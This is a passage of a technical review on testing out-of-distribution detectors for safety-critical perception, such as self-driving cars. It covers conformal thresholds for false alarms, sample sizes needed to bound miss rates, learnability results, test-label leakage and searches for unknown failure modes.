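where D_j(x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to the center of class j. Under the assumption, GEM equals the logarithm of the familiar density plus a constant. With the matching threshold, it makes exactly the same decisions as the ideal detector.

Morteza and Li illustrate this with two classes on a line, centered at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. At x = 6, far outside both classes, the softmax confidence is almost 100% because the point is much closer to one center than to the other. At x = 0, halfway between the centers, the confidence is only 50%, even though familiar inputs are about 800 times as common there as at x = 6. Softmax confidence therefore wrongly ranks x = 6 as more familiar than x = 0, while GEM ranks them correctly.

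To use GEM with a neural network, they apply the Gaussian assumption to the model's internal features. They then compared it with other scores on six collections of outliers:

| Score | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| Energy | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.0% | 57.0% |
| GEM | 37.2% | 57.0% |

GEM performs almost exactly like the older Mahalanobis score, which makes sense because the two differ noticeably only where an input is about equally close to several classes. On CIFAR-10, both did worse than the energy score, which is computed from the classifier's raw outputs. Morteza and Li prove that the energy score is not always optimal under their assumption.

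The provably ideal score can do worse than other scores for two likely reasons. First, the features may not be Gaussian. Second, rejecting the inputs with the lowest density of familiar data is the best strategy only if outliers are spread evenly over the feature space. If they gather in certain places, the best detector compares the density of familiar inputs with the density of outliers, and nobody knows the density of outliers that a car hasn't encountered yet. The theorem also applies to the features, not the images, so if the model gives a dog the same features as a familiar cat, GEM will accept the dog.

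A developer can at least test the Gaussian assumption. If it holds, the squared distances of familiar inputs from their own class centers follow a chi-squared distribution, which gives the fraction of inputs expected beyond any given distance. If the expected fraction beyond the detector's threshold is 5% but 12% of held-out familiar inputs lie there, the assumption is wrong at the threshold. A match would still leave greater distances unchecked, because few familiar inputs lie that far out.

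## What statistics can guarantee about false alarms and misses

A developer can estimate how often a detector raises false alarms by counting the alarms on recorded ordinary drives, because future ordinary drives will probably resemble them. Misses are harder to estimate because the developer can only test on outliers that somebody has already collected, and future outliers may be different. Statistics therefore support a much stronger claim about false alarms than about misses.

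### A threshold from 999 familiar scores

Conformal prediction methods compare a new score with the scores of a calibration set, which here contains familiar images that the developer kept out of training. Suppose the calibration set has 999 images and the developer will tolerate false alarms on 1% of familiar images. The developer then sorts the 999 scores and rejects a new image only if its score is above the 990th smallest.

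The proof only requires counting. Adding the score of a new familiar image to the 999 makes 1,000 scores. If nothing distinguishes the new image from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. It exceeds the 990th smallest calibration score only if it takes one of the last ten places, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Tied scores can only lower this chance. For N calibration scores and a target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

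k = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) sets its OOD threshold this way.

The proof assumes that the 1,000 images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. This assumption holds if the images are picked at random from one large pool, but not if the calibration images come from summer and the new images from winter. It also fails if the developer tuned the detector on the calibration images, because the detector may then score them as more familiar than new ones.

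When an assumption fails, a threshold can produce more false alarms on new data than intended. *RESCUE* (2026) describes tests in which one robot monitor had a target of 5% false alarms on validation data but reached 26.5% in the evaluation. Outliers hidden in the calibration set usually do less harm to the false alarm rate. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that they tend to have high scores, which raise the threshold and push false alarms below the target. The higher threshold also means that more outliers are missed. If the hidden outliers score lower than the familiar images, false alarms can exceed the target.

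The guarantee holds for any score, however bad. A detector that scores images at random will also raise false alarms on 1% of familiar images, but it will miss 99% of outliers.

### One calibration set may be unlucky

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. The developer has only one, and the threshold it produces may be too low. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* how much the false alarm rate can vary between calibration sets. If the images are independent and the scores have no ties, the true false alarm rate for 999 calibration scores and a 1% target follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. Its average is 1%, but almost half of all calibration sets give a higher rate, and about 7% give a rate above 1.5%.

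Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on house-number images. They made 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each, set a target of 10%, and estimated the true rate for each set on the more than 520,000 remaining images. The 53 rates closely matched the predicted distribution, which has a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points for calibration sets of that size.

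A developer who wants the true false alarm rate to be at or below 1% for at least 90% of calibration sets, not just on average, has to raise the threshold from the 990th to the 994th of the 999 scores. This lowers the average false alarm rate to 0.6%, but the detector misses more outliers. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for such thresholds.

This calculation is valid only if the developer fixes the target before looking at the results. Bates and colleagues also derive a wider bound that holds for every threshold at once, so the developer can choose one afterwards. Using the wider bound meant missing more outliers, though how many more varied a lot. In their experiments, which allowed 20% of all alarms to be false, the share of outliers found fell from 67.9% to 61.1% on credit card fraud and from 41.7% to 9.6% on a dataset of digits.

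Novello and colleagues apply the same correction to published benchmarks. Correcting enough to be 99% sure of not underestimating false alarms lowers most detectors' AUROC by one or two points. A nearest-neighbor score, for example, drops from 0.907 to 0.897 on CIFAR-10 with near outliers. They point out that the best methods often lead by a fraction of a point, so some of those leads may be due to chance. The correction accounts only for uncertainty about familiar images, not for differences between the benchmark's outliers and those on the road.

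### Alarms per hour

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% per frame means about 1,080 false alarms an hour. To get one false alarm an hour, the developer would have to set a target rate of 1 in 108,000. That would take at least 107,999 calibration scores, since 999 scores can only support a target as low as 1 in 1,000.

Few studies report this conversion, although it can change how a detector is judged. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) applies it to detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. With thresholds set to catch 90% of the unusual frames, the median was about 31,931 false alarms per 36,000 frames, which is one hour of video at ten frames a second.

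Neighboring frames are not independent. For example, low sun may trigger the detector for a full second and cause 30 false alarms. If all false alarms came in runs of 30, the 1,080 alarms an hour would be 36 separate events, which is still too many for a car that brakes each time. This dependence also weakens the calibration, because 999 consecutive frames cover 33 seconds on one road, and a frame from another road is not exchangeable with them.

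One remedy is to calibrate on whole drives. The developer takes the highest score from each of, say, 99 familiar drives of similar length and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these maxima. If a new drive is exchangeable with the 99, the chance that it contains any false alarm is at most 5%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives this kind of guarantee for robot runs, provided the conditions don't change. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a similar threshold without the small correction for sample size, so it calls its error rate approximate.

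Developers can also count alarm events directly. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this for monitors that predict when a car's planned path will bring it too close to another road user. These monitors are not OOD detectors, but the same counting method can be used for both. A run of consecutive alarms counts as one event, and the event is false if no hazard occurs during it or in the next three seconds. At one false event every two minutes, the best monitor detected between 33.6% and 54.0% of hazardous episodes, depending on the planning software. The test data contained only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour. Even with no false alarms, a team would need about three hours of driving to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that.

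### Combining frames

A system can wait for several frames to agree before it reacts. Suppose a detector raises false alarms on 1% of familiar frames and misses 10% of outlier frames. The table shows what happens over three frames if its errors are independent.

| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One frame only | 1% | 10% |
| Any of three frames | 2.97% | 0.1% |
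| At least two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27.1% |

The two-of-three rule reduces both errors. But if the detector always makes the same decision on all three frames, every row becomes 1% and 10%, and combining the frames gains nothing. Real frames fall between these two cases. *TRIM* (2026) tests a monitor of a 3D object detection model. With a threshold that catches 95% of the problems, the monitor's false alarm rate was 82.6% using one frame and 77.4% using eight. The gain is probably small because neighboring frames contain much the same information.

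Other filters have a larger effect. *LSRE* (2025) describes a monitor for simulated driving that uses two thresholds, one to start an alarm and another to end it, so that small fluctuations don't switch it on and off. Over 30 minutes of normal driving, this reduced the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98%. There were no hazards in those 30 minutes, so the comparison doesn't measure how many more hazards the monitor would miss with the filter. Waiting for two extra frames also delays the alarm by 0.07 seconds at 30 frames a second, in which time a car at 70 km/h travels 1.3 m.

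More elaborate ways of combining frames can break the guarantee. A conformal p-value is roughly the share of calibration scores at least as unfamiliar as the new image's score. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine many p-values into one decision, assumes that the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values are dependent, even for independent images, because they all use the same calibration set. If the test combines three times as many images as the calibration set contains, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% rises to about 20.5%. Bates and colleagues also provide a corrected test.

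*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor that checks whether a learned safety condition holds, rather than whether inputs are unfamiliar. The monitor accumulates evidence over time. As long as the condition holds, the chance of any alarm during an episode stays below a chosen limit.

### How many outliers without a miss

For misses, suppose a tester shows the detector n independent outliers and it rejects them all. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any m for which that chance is below 5%. The largest miss rate that remains possible is

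m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or about 3/n. For 100 outliers it is 3%. To support the 0.5% limit from the earlier safety budget, the tester needs 598 outliers without a miss. That limit applied to inputs on which the monitored model errs, so if the model errs on one shifted input in five, the tester needs about 3,000 shifted inputs to find 598 such errors.

One miss raises the required number of outliers to about 950, and two misses raise it to about 1,260. The tester has to choose this number in advance, because otherwise a team could repeat the 598-outlier test with new outliers until the detector happens to pass. A detector that misses exactly 0.5% of outliers has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts.

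Good detectors can also fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 0.25%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 598 outliers. A team that expects its detector to be only slightly better than required should plan a larger test that allows a few misses.

The outliers also have to be independent. If the detector always caught either all or none of the outliers in a scene, a perfect score on the 13 scenes of LostAndFound would only support the claim that the miss rate is at most 21%.

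Even a perfect score on 598 independent outliers supports a claim only about the population the tester sampled. If the outliers were a random sample of the crates that a fleet recorded in Germany, the 0.5% bound applies to such crates, but not to mattresses or to crates in a country where they look different.

### The argument that there are never enough images

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that this problem undermines almost all testing of vision models. Their subtitle is "Why You Will Never Have Enough Images". They start from the very low failure rates that safety requires, such as 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles. A test that supports such a rate needs a very small margin of error. They then argue that ordinary test sets can't provide one, because people don't choose the images at random. Dataset creators decide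 on some classes and collect pictures for each, often from the web. The error of the resulting accuracy estimate is

mean squared error = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here n is the number of test images, N is the number of images the model could ever receive, and σ² measures how much the model's results vary between images. ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right, and E[ρ²] is the expected value of ρ².

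If the images are a random sample, E[ρ²] is about 1/N, which cancels N and leaves a mean squared error of roughly σ²/n. A random sample of 10,000 images then gives the accuracy to within about half a percentage point, however many images are possible. Without random selection, ρ² isn't guaranteed to be that small. In the worst case, the bound on the error doesn't depend on n, so a larger test set isn't necessarily better. The tester also can't estimate ρ from the test set. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of ten.

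One of their illustrations is less convincing because it doesn't describe real test sets. They assume a correlation of 0.1, calculate that a test on half of all possible images would then be as accurate as one on 100 random images, and conclude that a tester needs at least half the population to get within five percentage points. But the limit on ρ² in the same paper allows a correlation of 0.1 only if the test set contains at least about 1% of all possible images, and real test sets contain a vastly smaller share.

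In the earlier example with fog and fallen cargo, the test set contained too little cargo, so the measured miss rate was 0.5% when the true rate was 5%. Testing on a million images with the same mix would only make the incorrect 0.5% estimate more precise.

Goldman and Tsotsos apply the same objection to OOD detectors, because researchers also evaluate them on test sets. They recommend instead studying how a model reaches its decisions. That may well reveal faults, but it doesn't produce a miss rate to use in a safety budget.

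### Narrower claims

Goldman and Tsotsos accept that random samples give sound estimates and that random sampling is possible in some narrow domains. For example, a hospital can collect every X-ray it takes in a year. If next year's X-rays are similar, the collection serves as a random sample for that hospital, but applying it to other hospitals requires further assumptions. Cheng and colleagues make a similar proposal for cars, treating a year of fleet recordings as the population.

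A carmaker could therefore claim that the detector misses at most 0.5% of the model errors that shifted inputs cause in this fleet in a similar year. People would have to find those errors in randomly chosen recordings, because a search based on the detector's alarms would leave out the errors it missed. At the rates assumed in the earlier budget, finding 598 errors means searching about three million kilometers of recordings, which is expensive but conceivable for a large fleet.

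Directly testing for a rate of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour is impractical because it would take about 300 million hours without a failure. The budget instead multiplies three larger rates: how often shifts occur, how often the model then errs, and how often the detector misses the error. This reduces the amount of testing, but each rate needs its own random sample.

### Stratified sampling

A tester can also divide the hazards into groups, or strata, test each one separately, and weight the results by how often each group occurs on the road. In the fog and cargo example, this gives the correct 5%. It also lets the tester collect extra images of cargo without distorting the overall estimate.

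Goldman and Tsotsos object that the weights have to come from a reliable outside source, such as a random sample of road conditions, and that weighting can't correct a bias within a group. If all the pictures of cargo show crates, weighting them doesn't provide an estimate for mattresses. Testers therefore have to know which conditions affect the detector before choosing the groups.

The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of groups. Setting a 0.5% limit for each of ten groups, at 95% confidence per group, requires 5,980 outliers without a miss. There is still a good chance that at least one of the ten limits is wrong. To be 95% confident in all ten, the tester needs about 1,060 outliers per group. Five kinds of weather, four light levels and ten kinds of object would make 200 groups, many of them with hardly any examples. Stratified sampling works well for a few known differences,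 but it can't cover every combination.

### Redundant detectors

Using two detectors could greatly reduce the testing needed if their misses were independent. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 5% of outliers takes only 59 test outliers, provided it misses none of them. If two detectors each miss 5% of outliers independently, both miss 0.25% of them. Testing that joint rate directly would take almost 1,200 outliers.

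However, a shared cause of misses can undo most of this benefit. Suppose each detector misses 1% of outliers in clear weather and 41% in fog, and fog accounts for 10% of outliers. Each then misses 5% on average. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss the same outlier in 1.7% of cases, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent overall. Detectors that use the same camera or the same model features are likely to share such causes.

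Treating monitors' misses as independent is sometimes a reasonable approximation. In the runway test by Dario and colleagues, the monitors let errors through on 10.5% of the original images, compared with about 10.0% expected for independent monitors with the same individual miss rates. Each monitor missed about four errors in five, and the result doesn't establish independence when misses are rare or under other conditions.

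A tester who doesn't want to assume independence can run both detectors on the same outliers and count those that both miss. To support a joint miss rate of 0.5%, the tester again needs 598 outliers without a joint miss. A second detector may well make the car safer, but it reduces the testing needed only if the developer has separate evidence that the two fail independently.

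## Testing for the unknown with known examples

A test result applies only to the population that the outliers came from, so the safety argument for a detector can become circular. The detector should catch unknown unknowns, meaning hazardous kinds of input that nobody on the development team has thought of. But every outlier in the test set is something that somebody thought of, found or made. However large the test set is, it cannot determine the miss rate on the outliers that nobody chose, which are the ones the safety claim is about.

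### One detector, two miss rates

Suppose a detector misses 6% of the outliers in a large test. On the road, 80% of outliers are of the tested kinds, and it misses 6% of those too. The other 20% are of a kind that the test left out, and it misses 60% of those. Its real miss rate is

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 60% = 16.8%

Testing more outliers of the same kinds would make the 6% estimate more precise but wouldn't move it toward 16.8%. The team doesn't know how often untested kinds occur or how often the detector misses them. If it knows only that untested kinds make up 20% of outliers, the real miss rate could be anywhere from 4.8% to 24.8%. If it doesn't know their share either, it can rule out almost no miss rate from the test alone.

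More generally, let A be the set of inputs the detector accepts, and let Q be a population of outliers. The miss rate is Q(A), the share of Q that lies in A. If A contains any region where an outlier could lie, some population has all its outliers in that region and the detector misses all of them; otherwise, the detector never misses. The worst-case miss rate across all conceivable outlier populations is therefore either 0% or 100%, and a finite test can't show that it is 0%.

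This argument shows that any miss rate claimed for unknown outliers depends on an assumption about what they are like. It doesn't imply that a detector will fail in use, because outliers on the road aren't chosen to defeat it.

*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a detector with a hidden blind spot. The detector checks each feature of an input separately and counts how many are below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. On ADBench, a large collection of anomaly detection datasets, it ranked second of five detectors, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the others, including recent deep-learning methods. But if the training data form a ring, the detector gives a point at the center the lowest possible anomaly score, because both its coordinates are ordinary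 even though the point is far from all the training data. *ADBench* (2022) reports that how well unsupervised detectors perform depends heavily on whether their assumptions fit the type of anomaly.

### When a detector can be learned

Since some assumption is necessary, theorists have asked which assumptions are enough. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) examines this question. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), covers both error rates and AUROC.

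They consider a list of possible worlds, each with one distribution of familiar inputs and one of outliers. A training method sees n familiar inputs from one of these worlds, but no outliers, and produces a rule hₙ for accepting and rejecting inputs. The risk R(hₙ) combines the rule's errors on familiar inputs and on outliers, weighted by how often outliers occur. Detection is learnable if a single training method satisfies

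average of R(hₙ) − lowest achievable R ≤ ε(n)

in every world on the list, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The lowest achievable risk is that of the best rule of the permitted type, such as the best network of a given design.

Except in trivial cases, no method can do this if the list contains every possible world, because familiar inputs and outliers can overlap. A distant dark shape, for example, might be a car or a crate. The best rule accepts the shape if crates are rare and rejects it if they are common. The training data contain no crates, so they look the same whether crates are rare or common, and the method cannot determine which rule to produce.

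Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for cases where no input could be both familiar and an outlier. It applies if three conditions hold: for every input, some permitted rule rejects it; the permitted rules can accept infinitely many inputs; and the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many ways the rules can divide up a set of inputs. Neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension, which in ordinary supervised learning normally guarantees that learning works. A similar theorem holds for AUROC, so switching to that metric doesn't avoid the problem.

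They also prove that learning is possible under some conditions:

- The number of possible inputs is finite. For standard fully connected networks, this is both necessary and sufficient when familiar inputs and outliers don't overlap. Digital images meet the condition, but a small color image can take 256³⁰⁷² forms, and the theorem only promises success as the training data grow without limit.
- The list contains finitely many distributions of familiar inputs, and for each of them one rule comes close to the best possible result on the familiar inputs and on every outlier population that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues call this compatibility. A developer can't check it by testing, because it concerns the outliers that are missing from the test.
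- Familiar inputs and outliers together are spread fairly evenly, with a density that stays between two fixed limits. This prevents the outliers from all gathering in one tiny accepted region. Some further conditions on the permitted rules are also necessary.

Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when outliers clearly differ from familiar images in both content and style, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. The first conclusion is of limited help to a carmaker, because images of a crate and a car taken by the same camera have the same style.

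Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that detection becomes learnable if every outlier is more than a fixed distance τ from every familiar input. Their procedure accepts an input only if it couldn't be an outlier under any scenario consistent with the training data. With a gap of τ, that means accepting any input within τ of a training input.

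Suppose the inputs are points on a line, the training inputs are 1, 2 and 4, and τ is 0.6. The detector accepts everything from 0.4 to 2.6 and from 3.4 to 4.6. It never misses an outlier, but it raises a false alarm if a familiar input lies at 3. More training data gradually fills such holes, so the false alarm rate falls toward zero. Without a guaranteed gap, an outlier might lie right beside any training input, so the procedure accepts only exact copies of the training inputs and rejects almost every new familiar image. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no other method succeeds in that case either, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

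Their other results are mixed. A method may succeed with enough data, but the developer may not be able to calculate in advance how much is enough:

| Assumption about familiar inputs and outliers | Learnable with enough data? | Sufficient amount known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| More than τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs span a limited distance |
| No overlap, and one of the two has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs span a limited distance |
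| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (no holes or dents) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| No overlap, convex familiar region, and familiar inputs with a density | Yes | No |

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties like these. That is plausible, but a safety case would have to show that they hold for outliers nobody has seen. A developer can measure the gap between the training data and the known outliers, but the next outlier may be closer. The gap can also nearly disappear in the model's internal features, as it did for the dogs in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

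### Known outliers that also tune the detector

Developers often train or tune detectors with surrogate outliers, which are known outliers that stand in for the unknown ones. If the test outliers come from the same collection as the surrogates, the test measures how well the detector learned that collection.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) measured this effect in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. Their protocol, OD-test, uses one dataset of familiar images, a second of outliers for tuning the detector, and a third of different outliers for testing it. For example, the familiar images might be everyday photographs, the tuning outliers handwritten digits, and the test outliers pictures of clothing. The researchers rotated seven image collections and two kinds of random noise through these roles, which gave 308 combinations for each method.

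One method was an ordinary classifier trained to separate the familiar images from the tuning outliers. With only two datasets, its accuracy on new images was nearly perfect. On the third dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods that could adapt more to the tuning outliers generally lost more accuracy. ODIN, the method Liang and colleagues proposed, only adjusts a few settings of a confidence score. It performed best but still averaged below 80%.

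The networks are old, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current detectors. The protocol is still useful because it measures how detectors perform when the outliers change. However, the third dataset is also a public collection that somebody chose. Averaging over 308 combinations makes the result depend less on any one choice, but all the combinations come from the same small pool of datasets.

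Even tuning only a few settings makes a detector depend on the outliers used for tuning. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several recent detectors on different outlier collections from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. A detector's FPR95 varied considerably with the collection, enough to change which detector ranked best. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) describes an extreme case in which one value of a setting worked better on one class of anomalies but gave terrible results on another, and a different value did the reverse.

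Mondal and colleagues propose tuning without any outside outliers. The developer:

1. withholds a few familiar classes at random and trains a copy of the monitored model on the rest;
2. repeats this with other random choices of classes;
3. searches for the detector settings that best separate the withheld classes from the others, on average over all the copies;
4. uses those settings with the original model, which has trained on every class.

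Withholding too few classes gives the detector little to learn from, while withholding too many makes the copies unlike the original model. Mondal and colleagues choose how many to withhold by checking the tuned settings on fresh samples. Their method consistently beat tuning on random noise or on slightly manipulated familiar images for detectors with many settings, but all the approaches did about equally well for detectors with few.

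This makes the choice of outliers less arbitrary, but the withheld classes are still things that somebody photographed and labeled. The method also relies on the conjecture that a detector tuned on withheld classes, which are near outliers, will catch far ones too. The object detection tests by Montoya and colleagues are a reason for caution, because the detectors flagged a larger share of near objects than of far ones.

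### Test labels that leak into the choice of model

Developers can also fit a detector to its test outliers even when they train it only on familiar data. During training, they save versions of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. If they report the checkpoint that did best on the test set, they have used the test labels to choose the model.

In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (October 2026), Lu and Yan measured how much this adds for detectors of unusual graphs, which are networks of connected points such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The shared code of UB-GOLD, a benchmark for this task, keeps the checkpoint with the highest AUROC on the test set. Of 14 other code bases they examined, eight also used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings.

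Choosing the checkpoint this way, rather than using the last one, raised the average AUROC of UB-GOLD's 12 detectors by 5.12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The gain was 9.84 points when the normal and anomalous graphs came from different datasets, which is the usual setup for testing OOD detectors. Competing detectors often differ by less than that, though the top two in the main comparison remained the top two however Lu and Yan chose the checkpoint.

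One study tested how much of the gain from picking the highest-scoring checkpoint was real by choosing the checkpoint on one half of the test graphs and measuring it on the other half. The gain was 6.50 points when the same graphs were used for both steps, but only 2.86 points when separate graphs were used. The other 3.64 points, a little over half of the gain, came from choosing and reporting on the same graphs. Even with randomly shuffled labels, picking the highest-scoring checkpoint raised AUROC by 3.80 points, so a developer can get a better score this way without a better detector.

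Separating the graphs removes the leak, but the test is still circular. The 2.86 points came from choosing a checkpoint using labeled anomalies of the same kinds as those in the other half. A developer can't do this for a kind of anomaly that nobody has thought of, because they have no labeled examples of it.

Lu and Yan also made anomalies by changing the internal structure of graphs without changing their size. In 81% of the 48 combinations of detector and change, AUROC was 60 or less, close to the 50 expected from guessing. A simple count of small patterns in the graphs detected the changes with an AUROC between 86 and 100. For the molecules, the share of combinations at 60 or less fell from 75% to 12.5% when the changes also made the graphs larger. A good benchmark score may therefore partly reflect a difference in size, much as an image detector may react to a different camera. Two recent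 detectors did find all six kinds of change.

### Models that may have seen the unknowns

Many detectors now start from a model that someone else trained on a huge collection of web images, so leaving a class out of the developer's own training data doesn't make it unfamiliar to the model.

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) includes tests of this kind with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Each test leaves one class out, gives CLIP the names of the remaining classes and the phrase "a photo of something", and checks which description fits each image. CLIP never receives the name of the missing class, but its training data presumably included many captioned pictures of it. Other detectors in the study use surrogate outliers from ImageNet-22k, with everything in ImageNet-1k removed. This keeps the test classes out of the surrogate outliers, but it doesn't change the data a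 model was pretrained on.

Earlier exposure to a test object can distort the result in either direction. A detector may accept the object because similar ones were common in the model's training data, as happened with the memos in Balachandran's document tests. Or the model may have learned features that separate the object from the familiar classes, which makes detection easier than it would be for something new. Broad pretraining is an advantage in use, because many of the things that fall onto roads are common objects that appear on the web. But it also means that a test on sofas and deer measures how the system handles objects that are outside its list of classes but common in its training data. The result may not hold for objects that are new to the model.

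A team can look for test objects that are newer than the pretraining data, such as a type of delivery robot released later. There will be few of these, and most will resemble something older. If the pretraining data is public, the team can also search it for each test object. If it isn't, the team should assume that a test object may be in it.

### Leaving out whole families

One way to respond to the circularity is to imitate it. The team sorts its known outliers into families, such as animals or fallen cargo, removes one family from all training and tuning, and measures the miss rate on that family. It then does the same for each of the others. The table shows invented results:

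| Family | Miss rate when tuning includes the family | Miss rate when tuning leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4% | 9% |
| Fallen cargo | 5% | 22% |
| Unusual vehicles | 3% | 7% |
| Road debris | 6% | 34% |
| Construction equipment | 7% | 18% |
| Average | 5% | 18% |

The 5% average applies to hazards the team already knows. The 18% average is a better estimate for a new family, and the 34% shows how wrong that estimate could be. The families have to differ substantially, because if scooters and mopeds are separate families, tuning on one will prepare the detector for the other, and the measured drop will be too small.

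Published tests of this kind disagree about how well detectors generalize. *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance for Mobile Robots* (2022) trained a detector with between one and twelve types of anomaly and repeated each test with 30 random selections. Training on more types improved the overall result, mainly because the training then covered more of the types in the test. Detection of types left out of training improved only slightly, and only with more than six training types. Collecting more kinds of known outlier may therefore do little to improve detection of unknown ones.

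*Multi-Normal Prototypes Learning for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports a more encouraging result. It used network traffic records with four types of attack, with one type in the training and validation data and another kept for the test. Its method detected the unseen type well, probably because it compares inputs with typical normal data and relies less on the few known attacks. This fits the OD-test result that performance drops less when the outliers change if a detector has less freedom to adapt to known outliers. But all four attack types come from the same dataset, so they may have more in common than a deer and a mattress do. *SaliencyCut* (2023) uses a similar protocol for images, called the "hard setting", in which training includes a single type of anomaly and the test contains only the other types.

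Leaving out families reduces the gap, because the team tests on outliers that are new to the detector. Suppose the team keeps 19 families out of tuning altogether, and the next family to appear on the road is exchangeable with them. By the counting argument behind conformal prediction, the chance that its miss rate is higher than all 19 is then at most 1 in 20. But this guarantee depends on exchangeability, and the families people can't think of may well be stranger and harder to detect than the ones they list. The method also estimates only one of the two missing numbers in the opening example, the miss rate on untested kinds of outlier. The team has to estimate the other, those kinds' share of all outliers, from vehicles in use.

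### Independent people looking for failures

Developers tend to test a detector against the problems they designed it to handle. In the safety process that Hodge and colleagues describe, independent testers verify the model before deployment with data that the developers couldn't train on. Testers of a detector also need to be free to choose the outliers. SMIRK's outside testers, for example, still worked with simple geometric shapes.

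To search for failures beyond a fixed test, the team gives outsiders access to the system and rewards them for each input that the detector wrongly accepts. People who clear roads, drive trucks or investigate accidents will probably think of hazards that software engineers won't. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) credits Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost with the idea of having people search for a model's confident errors. In that earlier work, people did the whole search, using their intuition to find patterns in the errors.

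Two groups working separately can also roughly estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered, using the same method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one group finds 20 kinds of failure, the other finds 15, and five kinds appear on both lists. The second group found a quarter of the first group's kinds, so its 15 are probably about a quarter of all kinds, which makes the total about 60. Together the groups have found 30, so about 30 remain.

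This estimate assumes that the groups search independently and that every kind is equally easy to find. Groups with similar backgrounds will think of the same things. If ten kinds appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, and only five would seem to remain undiscovered. A large overlap may therefore mean either that the search is nearly complete or that both groups missed the same kinds.

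Independent searchers reduce the gap by finding new kinds of failure. But as with a search through generated scenes, the number of failures they find doesn't give a miss rate, even if it is zero.

### Guided search for confident errors

People can check only a small part of a large collection of recordings, so it helps to direct them to the inputs most likely to contain failures. Lakkaraju and colleagues built an algorithm to do this. They use "unknown unknown" more narrowly than safety engineers do, to mean an input on which a model is confident and wrong.

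The algorithm works with any model that outputs a label and a confidence. It starts with the test inputs to which the model has confidently given one chosen label, such as "cat". It sorts these into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description. It then picks one input from each group and asks a person for the correct label. After that, it repeatedly chooses the group with the highest value of

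average reward so far + bonus for uncertainty

and asks about another input from that group. Each confident error earns a reward, minus a small charge for the person's time. The bonus is larger for groups that the search has rarely tried, so it doesn't settle too early on the first group with errors.

In one experiment, every dog in the training images was black and every cat was another color. The resulting model confidently labeled white and brown dogs as cats. The search soon concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and spent less time on white cats, which the model labeled correctly. It collected more reward than checking inputs at random or checking the lowest-confidence inputs first. It also did better than checking the inputs farthest from the training data, which a simple distance-based OOD detector would flag, even though that approach had access to the training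 data and the search didn't.

To test an OOD detector this way, a team would search the frames the detector accepted and ask people whether each contains something it should have rejected. This can reveal a kind of object that nobody listed in advance, which a test set of chosen outliers can't do.

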